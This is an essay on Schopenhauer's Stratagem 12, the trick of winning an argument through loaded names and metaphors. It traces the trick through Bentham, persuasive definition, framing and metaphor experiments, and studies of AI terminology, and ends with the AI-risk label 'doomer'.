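# Schopenhauer's Stratagem 12: Winning an Argument by Choosing the Names and Metaphors

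## What Stratagem 12 says and how a name can beg the question

Stratagem 12 is one of thirty-eight debating tricks that the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) described in a manuscript of about 1830. The speaker picks a name or metaphor for the thing in dispute that contains the conclusion he wants. For example, one man says that the police placed a suspect in safe custody, and another says that they threw him into prison. Both have told the audience what to think of the detention before giving any reason. Logicians call this begging the question (*petitio principii*), which means assuming the point that has to be proved. The trick is still common. In the dispute over artificial intelligence, for instance, opponents call people who think that AI may well cause human extinction "doomers".

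### The manuscript and its purpose

Schopenhauer never published the manuscript. He left it nearly complete but without headings, and its editors have given it various titles, including *Die Kunst, Recht zu behalten*, roughly "the art of coming out right". His friend and executor Julius Frauenstädt printed a selection three or four years after Schopenhauer's death. T. Bailey Saunders translated it into English in 1896, and Project Gutenberg put that version online in 2004 as *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer; the Art of Controversy*. Schopenhauer used a small part of the work in *Parerga and Paralipomena* in 1851, but held the rest back because by then he was sick of describing how people hide their vanity and obstinacy, as Davies recounts in *Eristic dialectic* (2015).

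The premise of the work is that winning a dispute and finding the truth are separate aims. Schopenhauer gives the example of someone who offers a proof of a true claim, only for an opponent to refute the proof. The bystanders conclude that the claim itself has been refuted, although other proofs of it may exist, and so the person who is right loses. Schopenhauer calls the art of disputing to win, whether one is right or wrong, "eristic dialectic". He compares it to fencing, since a fencing master does not ask which duellist had the better cause. He blames vanity for most of people's readiness to argue this way, but he also finds an excuse for it. People who drop a claim at the first good objection often discover later that the claim was true and only their proof was bad, so they learn to hold on.

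Schopenhauer says openly that his stratagems are for using dishonest tricks as well as defending against them, and that an honest man may have to beat a dishonest one with the same weapons. But the main task he sets for the study is to collect and analyse dishonest tricks so that people can recognise and defeat them in a real debate. Saunders warned readers that much of the essay is ironical. Stoneman (2019), in *Schopenhauer's Philosophical Critique of the Art of Persuasion*, finds a cynical level that gives tools to people who will argue regardless of the truth, and a deeper level beneath it. These questions of interpretation matter little for Stratagem 12, since the trick works the same way whatever Schopenhauer meant readers to do with it.

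### From metaphors to names

Schopenhauer begins with a special case, general ideas that have no name of their own and can only be discussed through a figure of speech. He advises the debater to choose at once a figure that favours his own side. His example is Spain, where the supporters of absolute monarchy were called *serviles* and their constitutional opponents *liberales*. The first name likens a political opinion to the conduct of a slave, and the second likens it to that of a free and generous man. Schopenhauer takes it as obvious that the liberals chose both. He adds that the Protestants chose that name for themselves, and also the name Evangelicals, while Catholics call them "heretics".

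He gives no evidence for either history. In the Spanish case, the German word *gewiß* ("surely") marks an inference that the people who gain from a pair of names also coined them. The guess is reasonable, but it would make a poor general rule, because groups sometimes adopt names that began as insults, as the Whigs and the Tories did. The stratagem does not depend on who coined the name, since a speaker benefits just as much from a slanted name that somebody else invented.

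The trick also works on things that already have a name. If your opponent proposes an "alteration", you call it an "innovation", because people dislike that word. If the proposal is your own, you do the reverse. You call what the proposal would replace "the existing order" when you defend it and "antiquated prejudice" when you attack it. Schopenhauer gives three names for religion. An impartial man says "public worship", a supporter says "piety", and an opponent says "superstition". Most of his other examples are pairs, such as "embarrassment" and "bankruptcy", or "sincere gratitude" and "good pay".

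Some of this is sharper in German. Saunders translates *die Geistlichkeit* and *die Pfaffen* as "the clergy" and "the priests", but *Pfaffen* is a term of contempt. Several of the later pairs are joined by an equals sign in the German text (*Glaubenseifer = Fanatismus*, religious zeal = fanaticism), which Saunders replaced with "or". The equals sign is better because both words refer to the same conduct and differ only in the judgment they express.

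Schopenhauer calls this the most frequent trick and says people use it by instinct. If he is right, "trick" and "stratagem" overstate how much people plan it. Most people who say "fanaticism" probably believe they are just describing what they see. Schopenhauer adds that a speaker's names for things often reveal his intended conclusion before he begins to argue.

### Where the conclusion goes in

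Saunders's wording matters most in the sentence that explains the trick. In his version, the speaker inserts what he wants to prove "in the definition" and then takes it out again by mere analysis. The German is *ins Wort, in die Benennung*, "into the word, into the naming." A definition is a statement, so a listener can ask for its grounds and propose a different one. In the cases Schopenhauer lists, nobody defines anything. The speaker who says "bigotry" uses the word and goes on talking, and a listener who replies to the rest of the sentence leaves the word unchallenged.

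From the name, Schopenhauer continues, the conclusion then follows by a "merely analytic judgement". The term is Kant's, for a judgement whose predicate is already part of the concept of its subject; "bachelors are unmarried" is the usual illustration. Nobody has to observe any bigots to know that bigotry is a fault. One does have to observe something to know whether a particular man's religion is bigotry, and that is the step the speaker has skipped. Spelled out, the argument about innovation runs like this:

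1. This proposal is an innovation.
2. Innovations are bad.
3. So this proposal is bad.

The form is valid, so any fault must lie in a premise, and which premise depends on what "innovation" means. If it means only something new, the first premise is true and the opponent has to grant it, but the second is a sweeping claim that nobody has defended. If it means something new and bad, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is the point in dispute. The speaker has proved nothing on either reading. The argument persuades a listener who takes the word in its neutral sense in the first premise and in its hostile sense in the second. In practice, he never gets to compare the two senses, because the speaker states only the first premise and leaves him to supply the rest.

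### Bentham's earlier account

The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) had already analyzed the same word. His papers on the fallacies of political debate first appeared in Étienne Dumont's French edition of 1816, and then in English in 1824 as *The Book of Fallacies*. Bentham credits Aristotle with identifying the fallacy of begging the question, but says he missed the most effective and hardest to detect way of committing it, which is to use a single name.

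He sorts names into three kinds. Neutral names, such as "desire", "labour" and "habit", describe a thing without approval or disapproval. Eulogistic names, such as "industry" and "generosity", add approval, and dyslogistic names, such as "lust" and "avarice", add disapproval. Names of the last two kinds are now often called "loaded words", meaning words that both describe a thing and express a judgement of it. Later writers have drawn further distinctions between loaded language, persuasive definition and framing.

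Bentham's analysis is more exact than Schopenhauer's. In his account, the speaker states one proposition and, by his choice of word, implies a second that expresses approval or disapproval of the same subject. "He is prodigal" states that a man spends a great deal and implies that his spending deserves blame. This second proposition commonly needs proof. Bentham adds that it is false wherever the use of the word is fallacious, but this goes too far, because a speaker can beg the question even when his conclusion is true. Someone who calls a real fraud a fraud before showing anyone the accounts has still assumed what he needed to prove.

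Bentham explains why the word "innovation" is convenient for politicians who want to stop an improvement. They cannot easily condemn it as an "improvement", since they would be saying that a good thing is bad. They can call it an "innovation" because an improvement is new, and newness is all that the word's etymology contains. Nobody can therefore immediately prove that they used the wrong word, but their supporters hear its bad sense and have an excuse to vote the measure down.

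Bentham answers by applying the condemnation to every innovation. Everything now established was once new, so a man who rejects a measure for being an innovation must also reject the Reformation and the House of Commons. If he replies that he means only violent and dangerous innovations, he has to say where he draws the line, and once he starts to do that he is no longer arguing from the word alone. Bentham accepts that there can be reasons to oppose change. Every new law takes labour and money, and many deprive people of something they are unwilling to give up. An opponent who points to a specific loss of this kind is giving a reason, and Bentham does not count such reasons as fallacies.

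He also records a bad defense. Some supporters of reform used to answer that time itself is the great innovator, and that their measure merely prevented a change or restored an earlier, better state of things. By denying that they were proposing anything new, they avoided the name but half admitted that a new thing would have deserved rejection.

The word "innovation" still means something new, but it has since changed from a term of blame to one of praise, and ministers and companies now use it to recommend a plan. If the three-line argument instead takes "innovations are good" as its second premise, it has the same flaw. The word's change fits Bentham's guess that all such words began neutral and gradually acquired praise or blame through association.

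In a separate chapter on what he calls impostor terms, Bentham describes a speaker who must defend something indefensible under its proper name. The speaker looks for a word that covers both this thing and something respectable. The example from private life is "gallantry", which can mean either courtesy towards women or adultery. A man who would never say "I am an adulterer" is flattered to be called a man of gallantry. The political example is the "influence" of the Crown, a word that covers both reasoning with members of Parliament and bending their will. Critics of the second practice call it corruption.

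Schopenhauer uses similar examples in Stratagem 12. He also lists gallantry and adultery, and he pairs influence with bribery. He pairs religious zeal with fanaticism, where Bentham had paired it with persecution. Yet he wrote that he had inquired widely and knew of no earlier work of the kind.

In a note to Stratagem 30, on appeals to authority, Schopenhauer cites the second volume of Bentham's *Tactique des assemblées législatives*, the French work to which Dumont had attached the treatise on fallacies. Saunders's translation leaves out this reference, which is in the German text. Schopenhauer had therefore used the work by the time he wrote the note. But the note concerns the weight of common opinion and does not show that he took Stratagem 12 from Bentham. The shared examples do not show it either, since Bentham himself treats "innovation" as an everyday cry in Parliament. Schopenhauer's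 claim to be first may also be narrower than it sounds in English. He says that nobody had done anything "in this sense" (*in diesem Sinne*), meaning a study of disputing that leaves truth out of account. Bentham, by contrast, kept to arguments about government measures and proposed to judge them by common honesty. He, too, believed that nobody had worked on the subject since Aristotle.

### Two neighbouring stratagems

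Two other entries on Schopenhauer's list are easy to confuse with this one. In Stratagem 6, the debater asks his opponent to grant the disputed point under another name, such as "good repute" in place of "honour", or "red-blooded animals" in place of "vertebrates". Davies traces it to Aristotle's account of circular argument. It succeeds when the opponent fails to notice that the two expressions are equivalent. The substitute need not express praise or blame, as the "vertebrates" example shows. The debater also asks openly for a premise, which the opponent is free to refuse, whereas in Stratagem 12 he asks for nothing. The two stratagems overlap slightly, since another of Schopenhauer's examples under Stratagem 6, "virtue" for "virginity", would fit either.

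Stratagem 32 is to dismiss a claim quickly by putting it into a hated category, as in "that is Spinozism" or "that is atheism". Schopenhauer points out that anyone who does this assumes that the claim is identical with the category or contained in it, and that somebody has already refuted the whole category. The accused can therefore reply that his view is not Spinozism, or ask to see the refutation of Spinoza. A man accused of "superstition" can make only the first kind of reply, because the word refers to no particular doctrine for him to defend. Calling an opponent a "heretic" is an example of both Stratagem 32 and Stratagem 12, but only Stratagem 12 can also be used to make one's own side look good.

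### Testing a name

Both men hoped that people would resist the tricks better if the tricks had names. Schopenhauer wished each had a short, fitting name that a debater could use to reproach an opponent on the spot. Bentham's remedies, in the modern edition of *The Book of Fallacies*, include a table of the fallacies to hang up in the debating chamber. Davies compares naming a trick to a football referee calling offside, but points out that a disputant is not the referee. There is no good theory of bad arguments to settle the matter, so the accusation becomes one more thing to quarrel about, and a truly obstinate opponent will ignore it. Davies still expects some deterrent effect if enough people know the most common tricks. But an accusation of begging the question needs proof like any other, since it can itself be a trick. In Stratagem 22, Schopenhauer advises a debater to reject an awkward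 premise by calling it a *petitio principii*, because the audience will readily mistake a claim close to the disputed point for the point itself.

Rewriting the argument is more useful than accusing its author. In the substitution test, the listener replaces the loaded word with a neutral description and checks whether the argument still holds. There may be no single neutral word, but Bentham remarks that with enough words one can express anything. "They threw him into prison" becomes "officers locked him in a cell on Monday and let him out on Thursday". If the speaker's complaint was that no court had ordered it, he can still make that complaint, and everyone can now see what it is. If the neutral description leaves him with nothing to object to, his only argument was his choice of verb. The test also works on flattering names. If "gallantry" becomes "he slept with a woman while married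 to another", the description is no longer charming, but the objection that he broke a promise to his wife is as strong as before.

A description passes the test if both parties to the dispute accept it as true and it leaves the disputed point open. In a quarrel over an innovation, "a rule that did not exist last year" is good enough, even if someone elsewhere would hear a sneer in it. The description does not have to be perfectly neutral, and perhaps no word is. Bentham comes close to saying so. He says that approval or hostility clings to many words almost as firmly as their meaning does, and he doubts that anyone could make all minds insensitive to the effect. Even "public worship", the term Schopenhauer's impartial man uses, might sound cold to a believer and too polite to an atheist. If the parties cannot find a description that passes the test, they probably disagree about the facts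 and should settle those first.

The objection that some harsh names are earned is harder to answer. Sometimes the mild word is the deceptive one. If a minister has been buying votes, a critic who insists on saying "influence" for the sake of neutrality helps the minister hide it. Under the substitution test, the critic may still say "corruption" once he has shown the payments and the votes and explained what is wrong with exchanging one for the other.

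Bentham does roughly this with "liberality", the name that governments like to give to their own spending. He argues that the money comes from unwilling contributors and that the man who hands it out uses it to buy gratitude and power for himself, and he calls this "depredation". A reader may find the word too strong for those two facts, but he knows the facts and can say why he disagrees. A speaker is entitled to the name only in the case he has argued. If he then opposes a soldier's pension as another depredation, without saying who will pay for it or what the soldier did to deserve it, he is using Stratagem 12.

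## Loaded language, framing and metaphor: how they differ and what experiments show

Stratagem 12 relies on loaded words, but a speaker can use a loaded word without using the stratagem. A judge who calls a man convicted of murder a murderer does not beg the question, because the trial has already settled whether he is one. Speakers can also influence people through definitions, framing and metaphor, which only partly overlap with the stratagem.

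### Changing what a word covers or how it feels

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, what it refers to, from its emotive meaning, its tendency to produce feelings in listeners. In *Persuasive Definitions*, the argumentation theorists Macagno and Walton (2008) repeat his example of a woman of fifty-nine. A speaker can call her an "elderly maid" or an "old spinster", and the second term encourages contempt for her.

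In 1938 Stevenson coined the term "persuasive definition" for changing what a word refers to while keeping its emotional charge. *Definition (4)*, an entry by the French research laboratory ICAR, gives his example of two people discussing a mutual friend. One says the friend has no culture because he is poorly educated and knows little about literature. The other replies that the friend has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and so has deeper culture than many better-educated people. The reply works because of what Stevenson called the "inertia" of meaning. Curtis (2014) explains in a review of *Emotive Language in Argumentation* that a word's emotional charge lingers for a while after its literal meaning has changed. People who admired culture when the word meant learning therefore still admire it when the word means originality.

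A quasi-definition does the opposite, changing a word's emotional charge but not what it refers to. Stevenson quotes a character who says that blackguards are the most sincere and interesting people imaginable. The word still refers to the same men, but the listener is now supposed to admire them. Macagno and Walton (2019), in *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation*, find the same technique in Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. When a debate moderator raised his offensive comments about women, Trump answered that neither he nor the country had time for "total political correctness". He kept using the phrase in hostile contexts until it suggested hypocrisy and wasted time, although it still referred to avoiding offence.

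Schopenhauer's debater picks an existing word that already has the charge he wants and applies it to the matter in dispute, without changing the word's coverage or charge. The Polish logician Tadeusz Pawlowski counted this replacement of terms as a further kind of persuasive definition. His example, reported in Pruś and Macagno (2024), *When Meaning Becomes Controversial*, is Gandhi's use of "Harijan", or "man of God", for the people whom other Indians called "untouchables". The new name presupposes that these people deserve respect. A speaker who kept the old name out of caution would not have been neutral either, because "untouchable" presupposes that they do not.

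A speaker can also redefine a word without announcing it. If the friend's defender just calls him "cultured", listeners may imagine a well-read man and never discover that the defender means something else.

### The separate claims in a loaded word

Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, argue that a loaded word compresses several steps of reasoning. They take the sentence "Bob is a traitor" and spell it out roughly as follows:

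1. Bob betrayed his friends' trust, and a traitor is someone who betrays another's trust. So Bob is a traitor.
2. Traitors are bad. So Bob is bad.
3. Anyone who trusts a traitor risks betrayal, which is undesirable. So nobody should trust Bob.

The first step classifies Bob, the second evaluates him, and the third recommends what to do about him. An opponent can challenge each step separately. He can dispute what Bob did, or accept the facts and deny that they amount to betrayal. He can also accept that Bob is a traitor but deny that this makes him bad, for instance if the friends were planning a robbery. Similarly, someone called a "doomer" can admit that he expects a disaster but deny that expecting one is a fault.

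Bentham had already separated the statement from the implied judgment. Macagno and Walton add the reasoning that leads to the classification and from the judgment to action. In their 2019 paper, they also ask whether the premise behind a classification is a definition or only a stereotype. If "politically correct" means avoiding language that might offend people, evidence about how a politician speaks can show that the phrase fits her. If the speaker assumes that politically correct people never say what they think, he is relying on a stereotype that the same evidence does not support.

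They are more tolerant of loaded words than Schopenhauer's list might suggest. In their view, such words are often reasonable and even necessary in arguments about values, and become fallacious when they keep people from asking questions or seeing the need to. An opponent who challenges the word puts the burden of proof back on the speaker. One of their examples comes from an interview with Barry Lynn, a clergyman who objected to daily religious meetings led by the head of a government department. When Lynn called the meetings a "ritual", the interviewer interrupted to call this a loaded term. Lynn agreed, and instead described them as a study session that included a prayer. He could still object to prayer in a government office without using the word "ritual".

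Curtis objects that emotional wording can never make an argument better, since phrasing doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. He is right that the emotion a loaded word arouses is not evidence, but someone who uses the word also makes claims, which can be true and relevant. For example, calling Bob a traitor asserts that he betrayed someone.

### Equivalent descriptions and selective ones

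"Framing" is the broadest of these terms, and researchers use it for two practices. Equivalence framing means describing the same outcomes in different ways, while emphasis framing means drawing attention to some features of an issue over others.

The best-known equivalence experiment is the disease problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in "The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (1981). They told participants that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 people read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 people read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D carried a one-third chance that nobody would die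 and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Yet 72% of participants chose the certain outcome when the wording was about saving lives, and only 22% did when it was about deaths. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples in "Investigating Variation in Replicability" (2014) and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

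If 600 people are at risk, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" give the same information, and a supporter of either programme can accept both sentences. "Saved" and "die" arouse different feelings, but neither word begs the question by presupposing that the certain outcome is better than the gamble. A speaker who picks the description that helps his case exploits his audience's psychology without assuming anything he would have to prove.

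Some researchers doubt that participants read the descriptions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than its counterpart. David Mandel (2014) found that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200", but Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found one after removing the ambiguity. If Mandel is right, some of the choices that seem irrational result from a reasonable reading of an incomplete description.

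Emphasis framing is closer to Stratagem 12. Macagno and Walton (2010) borrow an example with three descriptions of one event: "a tree is being cut down", "a tree is being murdered", and "a mean old man is cutting down that nice shady tree". They say that the facts are the same in each, but this understates the difference, because "murdered" condemns the act and "mean" condemns the man. A speaker can select features without condemning either. One neighbour might say that the tree shades a playground, and another that its roots are rotten. Both statements can be true, and each gives a reason that the other neighbour can weigh. The audience may lack half the relevant information, but neither neighbour has assumed the point in dispute. A neighbour who says "murder" does assume it, because the word means a wrongful killing and the neighbours are arguing about whether the felling is wrong.

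### What a metaphor carries over

Schopenhauer's advice about figures of speech is much the same as Aristotle's in the *Rhetoric* (III.2). Aristotle advises speakers to draw a metaphor from better things of the same kind when they want to praise something, and from worse ones when they want to blame it. For example, begging and praying are both ways of asking, so a speaker can say that a beggar prays or that a man at prayer begs. Aristotle adds that pirates in his day called themselves "purveyors".

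The metaphors in these examples convey praise or blame. A metaphor can also suggest what to do about a problem, as the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) argue in *Metaphors We Think With*. They first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. For the virus, people wanted to find the source, prevent its spread and teach better hygiene. For the beast, they wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. If readers apply the same reasoning to crime, "virus" should lead them to favor reducing poverty and improving schools, and "beast" to favor police and prisons.

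This inference is weaker than the one from "heretic" to "wrong". Nothing in the meaning of "beast" implies that longer prison sentences reduce crime. To reach that conclusion, a listener must also assume that crime resembles a beast in the ways that matter for policy. The speaker never states this assumption, and a listener who notices it can ask him to defend it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether readers reason this way by giving 485 students a short report on crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions contained the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group mainly proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. Most participants said the statistics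 were the most influential part of the report, and only 15 named the metaphor.

A second experiment, conducted online, used reports that differed by only one word and found a similar result, 71% and 54%. The effect disappeared when participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. It also disappeared in an experiment where the metaphor came at the end of the report and participants chose a topic for further investigation. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use the metaphor to interpret the information that follows it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they then found an effect when participants chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own.

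Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers pointed out in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) that the original experiments had no neutral version for comparison. Later sentences in the report also contained metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have supported the opening metaphor. Steen and colleagues added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions without the supporting metaphors. In two of their four experiments, they also recorded preferences before participants read the report.

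None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, with 1,026 participants, people's two preferred policies included an average of 1.05 enforcement measures when the report used "beast", 1.09 when it used "virus" and 1.10 when it used "problem". Where the researchers had also asked for preferences beforehand, reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever word the report used. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that the three smaller experiments could easily have missed a small effect, and they had run the largest one for that reason.

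In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, no longer meant the same thing to participants. Steen and colleagues had followed the earlier studies in counting these programmes as enforcement, but people in a new survey rated them as closer to social reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the policy and looked only at first choices, they found an effect of about five percentage points in the expected direction, both in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new one of their own. Under the old classification, the difference in the combined data was in the opposite direction.

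A result that depends so heavily on how the researchers classify one answer is weak support, even if they had a good reason for the change. Their reply offers better evidence from another new experiment, which left out the ambiguous policy and asked 521 participants to choose between police patrols and educational reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the "beast" group and 53.4% of the "virus" group.

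The metaphor probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the first experiments suggested. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that it could produce larger differences of opinion than those between Democrats and Republicans. In the 2015 experiment with two policies, the metaphor made a difference of less than 8 points, while the parties differed by about 22.

Metaphors have also failed to change opinions on other subjects. *Exploring metaphor's communicative effects in reasoning on vaccination* (2022) reports an experiment in which metaphorical wording affected how understandable readers found the arguments but not whether they agreed with them. The 2021 review *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* covers meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message, and concludes that the choice of version generally makes little difference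 to how persuasive the message is.

### When only the name changes

A change of name can make a large difference. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, interviewers ask whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. They ask some randomly chosen respondents about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". Kenneth Rasinski's "The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending" (1989) reports that, from 1984 to 1986, 20% to 25% of those asked about "welfare" said the country spent too little on it, compared with 63% to 65% of those asked about "assistance to the poor".

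Dislike of the word explains only part of the gap of about forty points. Some respondents may have understood "welfare" as particular cash programmes and "assistance to the poor" as including food, housing or medical care. In Macagno and Walton's terms, the two names can differ both in what they classify and in how they evaluate it, and the survey question does not separate these differences. The distinction may not matter to a politician choosing a name, but a citizen trying to answer him needs it, because a disagreement about which programmes to fund calls for a different reply from a prejudice against a word.

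### Names and metaphors for AI systems

Langer and colleagues ran similar experiments on the language of artificial intelligence. In "Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!" (2022), they gave people different names for systems that make or support decisions. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Both studies predate the public release of ChatGPT, and people who now use chatbots every day may rely less on the name to understand what they are judging.

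More recent work gives mixed results. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested wording that attributes human abilities to machines. They edited published articles about recommendation systems and about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants answered questions about responsibility for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

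The human-like wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and were inconclusive on the other. They also cite Inie and colleagues (2024), who found that human-like descriptions did not affect trust in AI systems overall, and Dorsch and Deroy (2025), who found no overall effect from calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable".

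To check that a single reading could change people's views, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles warning of severe dangers from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The researchers suggest that the content of a text may matter more than its style. But even these articles produced no clear change in answers about humans losing control of AI, so on that question the null result for wording may mean only that one reading session was too short or the measure too crude.

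Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did find an effect. Their 470 participants watched either no video or one of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated how far such models had each of forty mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the "companions" video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second study with 604 people replicated the result nine months later. Participants who saw the "machines" video were also less likely to rely on a model's answers when these were logically inconsistent.

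The two sets of results are compatible. Hou and colleagues kept the content of the articles the same and changed only the wording. Chen and colleagues' videos shared an introduction and a conclusion, but each had its own section explaining what language models are, and the "companions" version described them as potential social partners with agency and intentions. Viewers who then attributed more intentions to the models had accepted a claim made in the video. The experiment therefore shows that an extended comparison can change what viewers believe about the models, but not whether the word "companion" alone would have the same effect.

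In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They collected more than 12,000 responses over twelve months and identified twenty dominant metaphors. These metaphors and the attitudes implicit in them predicted how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to adopt it. But people who call AI a thief may distrust it because of the metaphor, or may have chosen the metaphor because they already distrusted AI. Schopenhauer's remark that people's names for things reveal their conclusions fits the second explanation.

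### One exposure and a long argument

Random assignment lets researchers conclude that a change of wording caused a change in the average answer. But an average can hide shifts in opposite directions, and most of these experiments measured answers within minutes of a single exposure. In a public dispute, people hear a label many times, often from someone they already trust or dislike. Hou and colleagues note that effects too small for their experiment to detect could still add up, or matter across a very large audience.

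Opponents also respond with their own labels and arguments. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) tested this with emphasis frames, including ones that presented an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech or as a danger to public safety. People who heard only one frame tended to move towards it, while those who heard both were more likely to choose the position that matched their existing values. An experiment in which only one side speaks may therefore overestimate a label's effect in a real debate, although using only one exposure may lead to an underestimate.

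None of these experiments followed a label from its invention to its general use or its disappearance. The interviewers who asked Americans about "welfare" could measure how negative the word had become by 1984, but they could not learn from the answers who had made it negative or how long that had taken.

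## "Doomer", "accelerationist" and "e/acc"

The labels in the dispute over artificial intelligence are new, and some went from internet slang to words used by presidential advisers within a few years. People mostly use "doomer" and "decel" for their opponents, while "e/acc" is a name that a group chose for itself. People have used "accelerationist" both for themselves and for their opponents.

### How "doomer" reached the AI debate

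"Doomer" has no known inventor. In the 2000s it circulated on internet forums about peak oil, the theory that oil production would soon decline and cause industrial society to collapse. Some who expected this called themselves doomers. In 2018 anonymous users of the message board 4chan turned the word into a cartoon character, a depressed young man with a cigarette in his mouth who has given up on the world and on his own life. He joined other cartoon types with rhyming names, including the "boomer" and the "zoomer". People also used the word for those who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe.

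In these older uses, a doomer has usually stopped trying. The word became common in arguments about AI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, where it often referred to people researching safeguards or lobbying for laws. It implies both that they think AI may well cause human extinction and that they are gloomy by temperament. A listener who accepts that they are gloomy can attribute the forecast to their temperament and may not ask about their reasons.

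Journalists now use the word too. In The Atlantic, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) found the industry's apocalyptic voices "more panicked" but also "harder to dismiss". A month later, NPR (2025) kept the quotation marks in a report on "AI Doomers" who wanted to "hit the brakes". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, September 2026), an Axios article on President Trump's attacks on AI regulation, used "AI doomerism" without quotation marks. Basu also wrote that Trump had declared war on "the AI safety panic", which is more slanted than "doomerism" because a panic is by definition an excessive fear.

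### Possible, likely, and a reason to stop

The word "doomer" conflates at least three views: that AI could cause human extinction, that it probably will, and that people should stop developing it. Many people hold one of these views without the others.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks the danger is serious, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A researcher who says 10% still thinks there is a 90% chance of avoiding that outcome. If a 10% estimate makes someone a doomer, then most of the researchers surveyed are doomers, and the word no longer describes a fringe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies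 at about 50%, which is a very different forecast from 10%.

Neither number is enough to decide what to do. David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger held that view while working for a company that builds AI. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* bases its case against AI on many kinds of catastrophic harm, "whether or not" AI brings about extinction. A reader could therefore want to halt AI without expecting it to kill everyone.

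Other writers define "doomer" differently. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, describes doomers as a community who believe that AI "could get so good it could be bad". Fortune (2026) defines the doomer mindset more broadly, as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. Someone who feared only mass unemployment might qualify. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, narrows the word to "AGI-is-nigh doomers" and criticizes those who said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, was close.

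People can shift between these meanings, as they did with "innovation" in Bentham's Parliament. A speaker refutes people who were certain of extinction by a particular date, and his audience concludes that he has also refuted people who think the chance is one in ten and want safety tests.

### The quarrel over using the word at all

People who take the risk seriously have argued among themselves about the label "doomer". Its opponents object that it turns a belief into an identity. A person can revise "I think this will probably end badly, given what I know" next month, whereas being a doomer is a fact about who he is. The label also divides people into doomers and non-doomers, and each camp starts to defend its members as well as its arguments. Opponents also complain that outsiders imposed the name, often to ridicule, and that its meaning is unclear. One of them had taken it to mean somebody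 who put the chance of doom above 80%, but asked around at a party and found that other people understood it differently. Suggested replacements included "people who assign 80% or more to doom" and the shorter "AI pessimist".

Critics of the doomers replied that they needed some short name for people who spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, because nobody can discuss the programme without referring to its supporters. The old name was "AI safety", but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known supporters, had given it up because he thought other causes had taken it over. The substitute "AI notkilleveryoneism" never caught on. One critic said this left him to choose between being inaccurate and being rude, and he preferred to be rude. "AI pessimist" is too broad, because it also fits people such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who is pessimistic about AI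 for other reasons and scathing about predictions of extinction. Others doubted that the word mattered much, because they thought social media would have made the debate tribal under any name.

The critics are right that a movement needs a name, and the movement is partly responsible for supplying one that people can use. But this justifies using the name only when discussing the movement. In an argument over whether AI will kill people, debaters can state the claim itself, and "AI will probably cause human extinction" is short enough. Saying "the doomers are wrong" instead saves a few words but leaves it unclear which claim the debater means.

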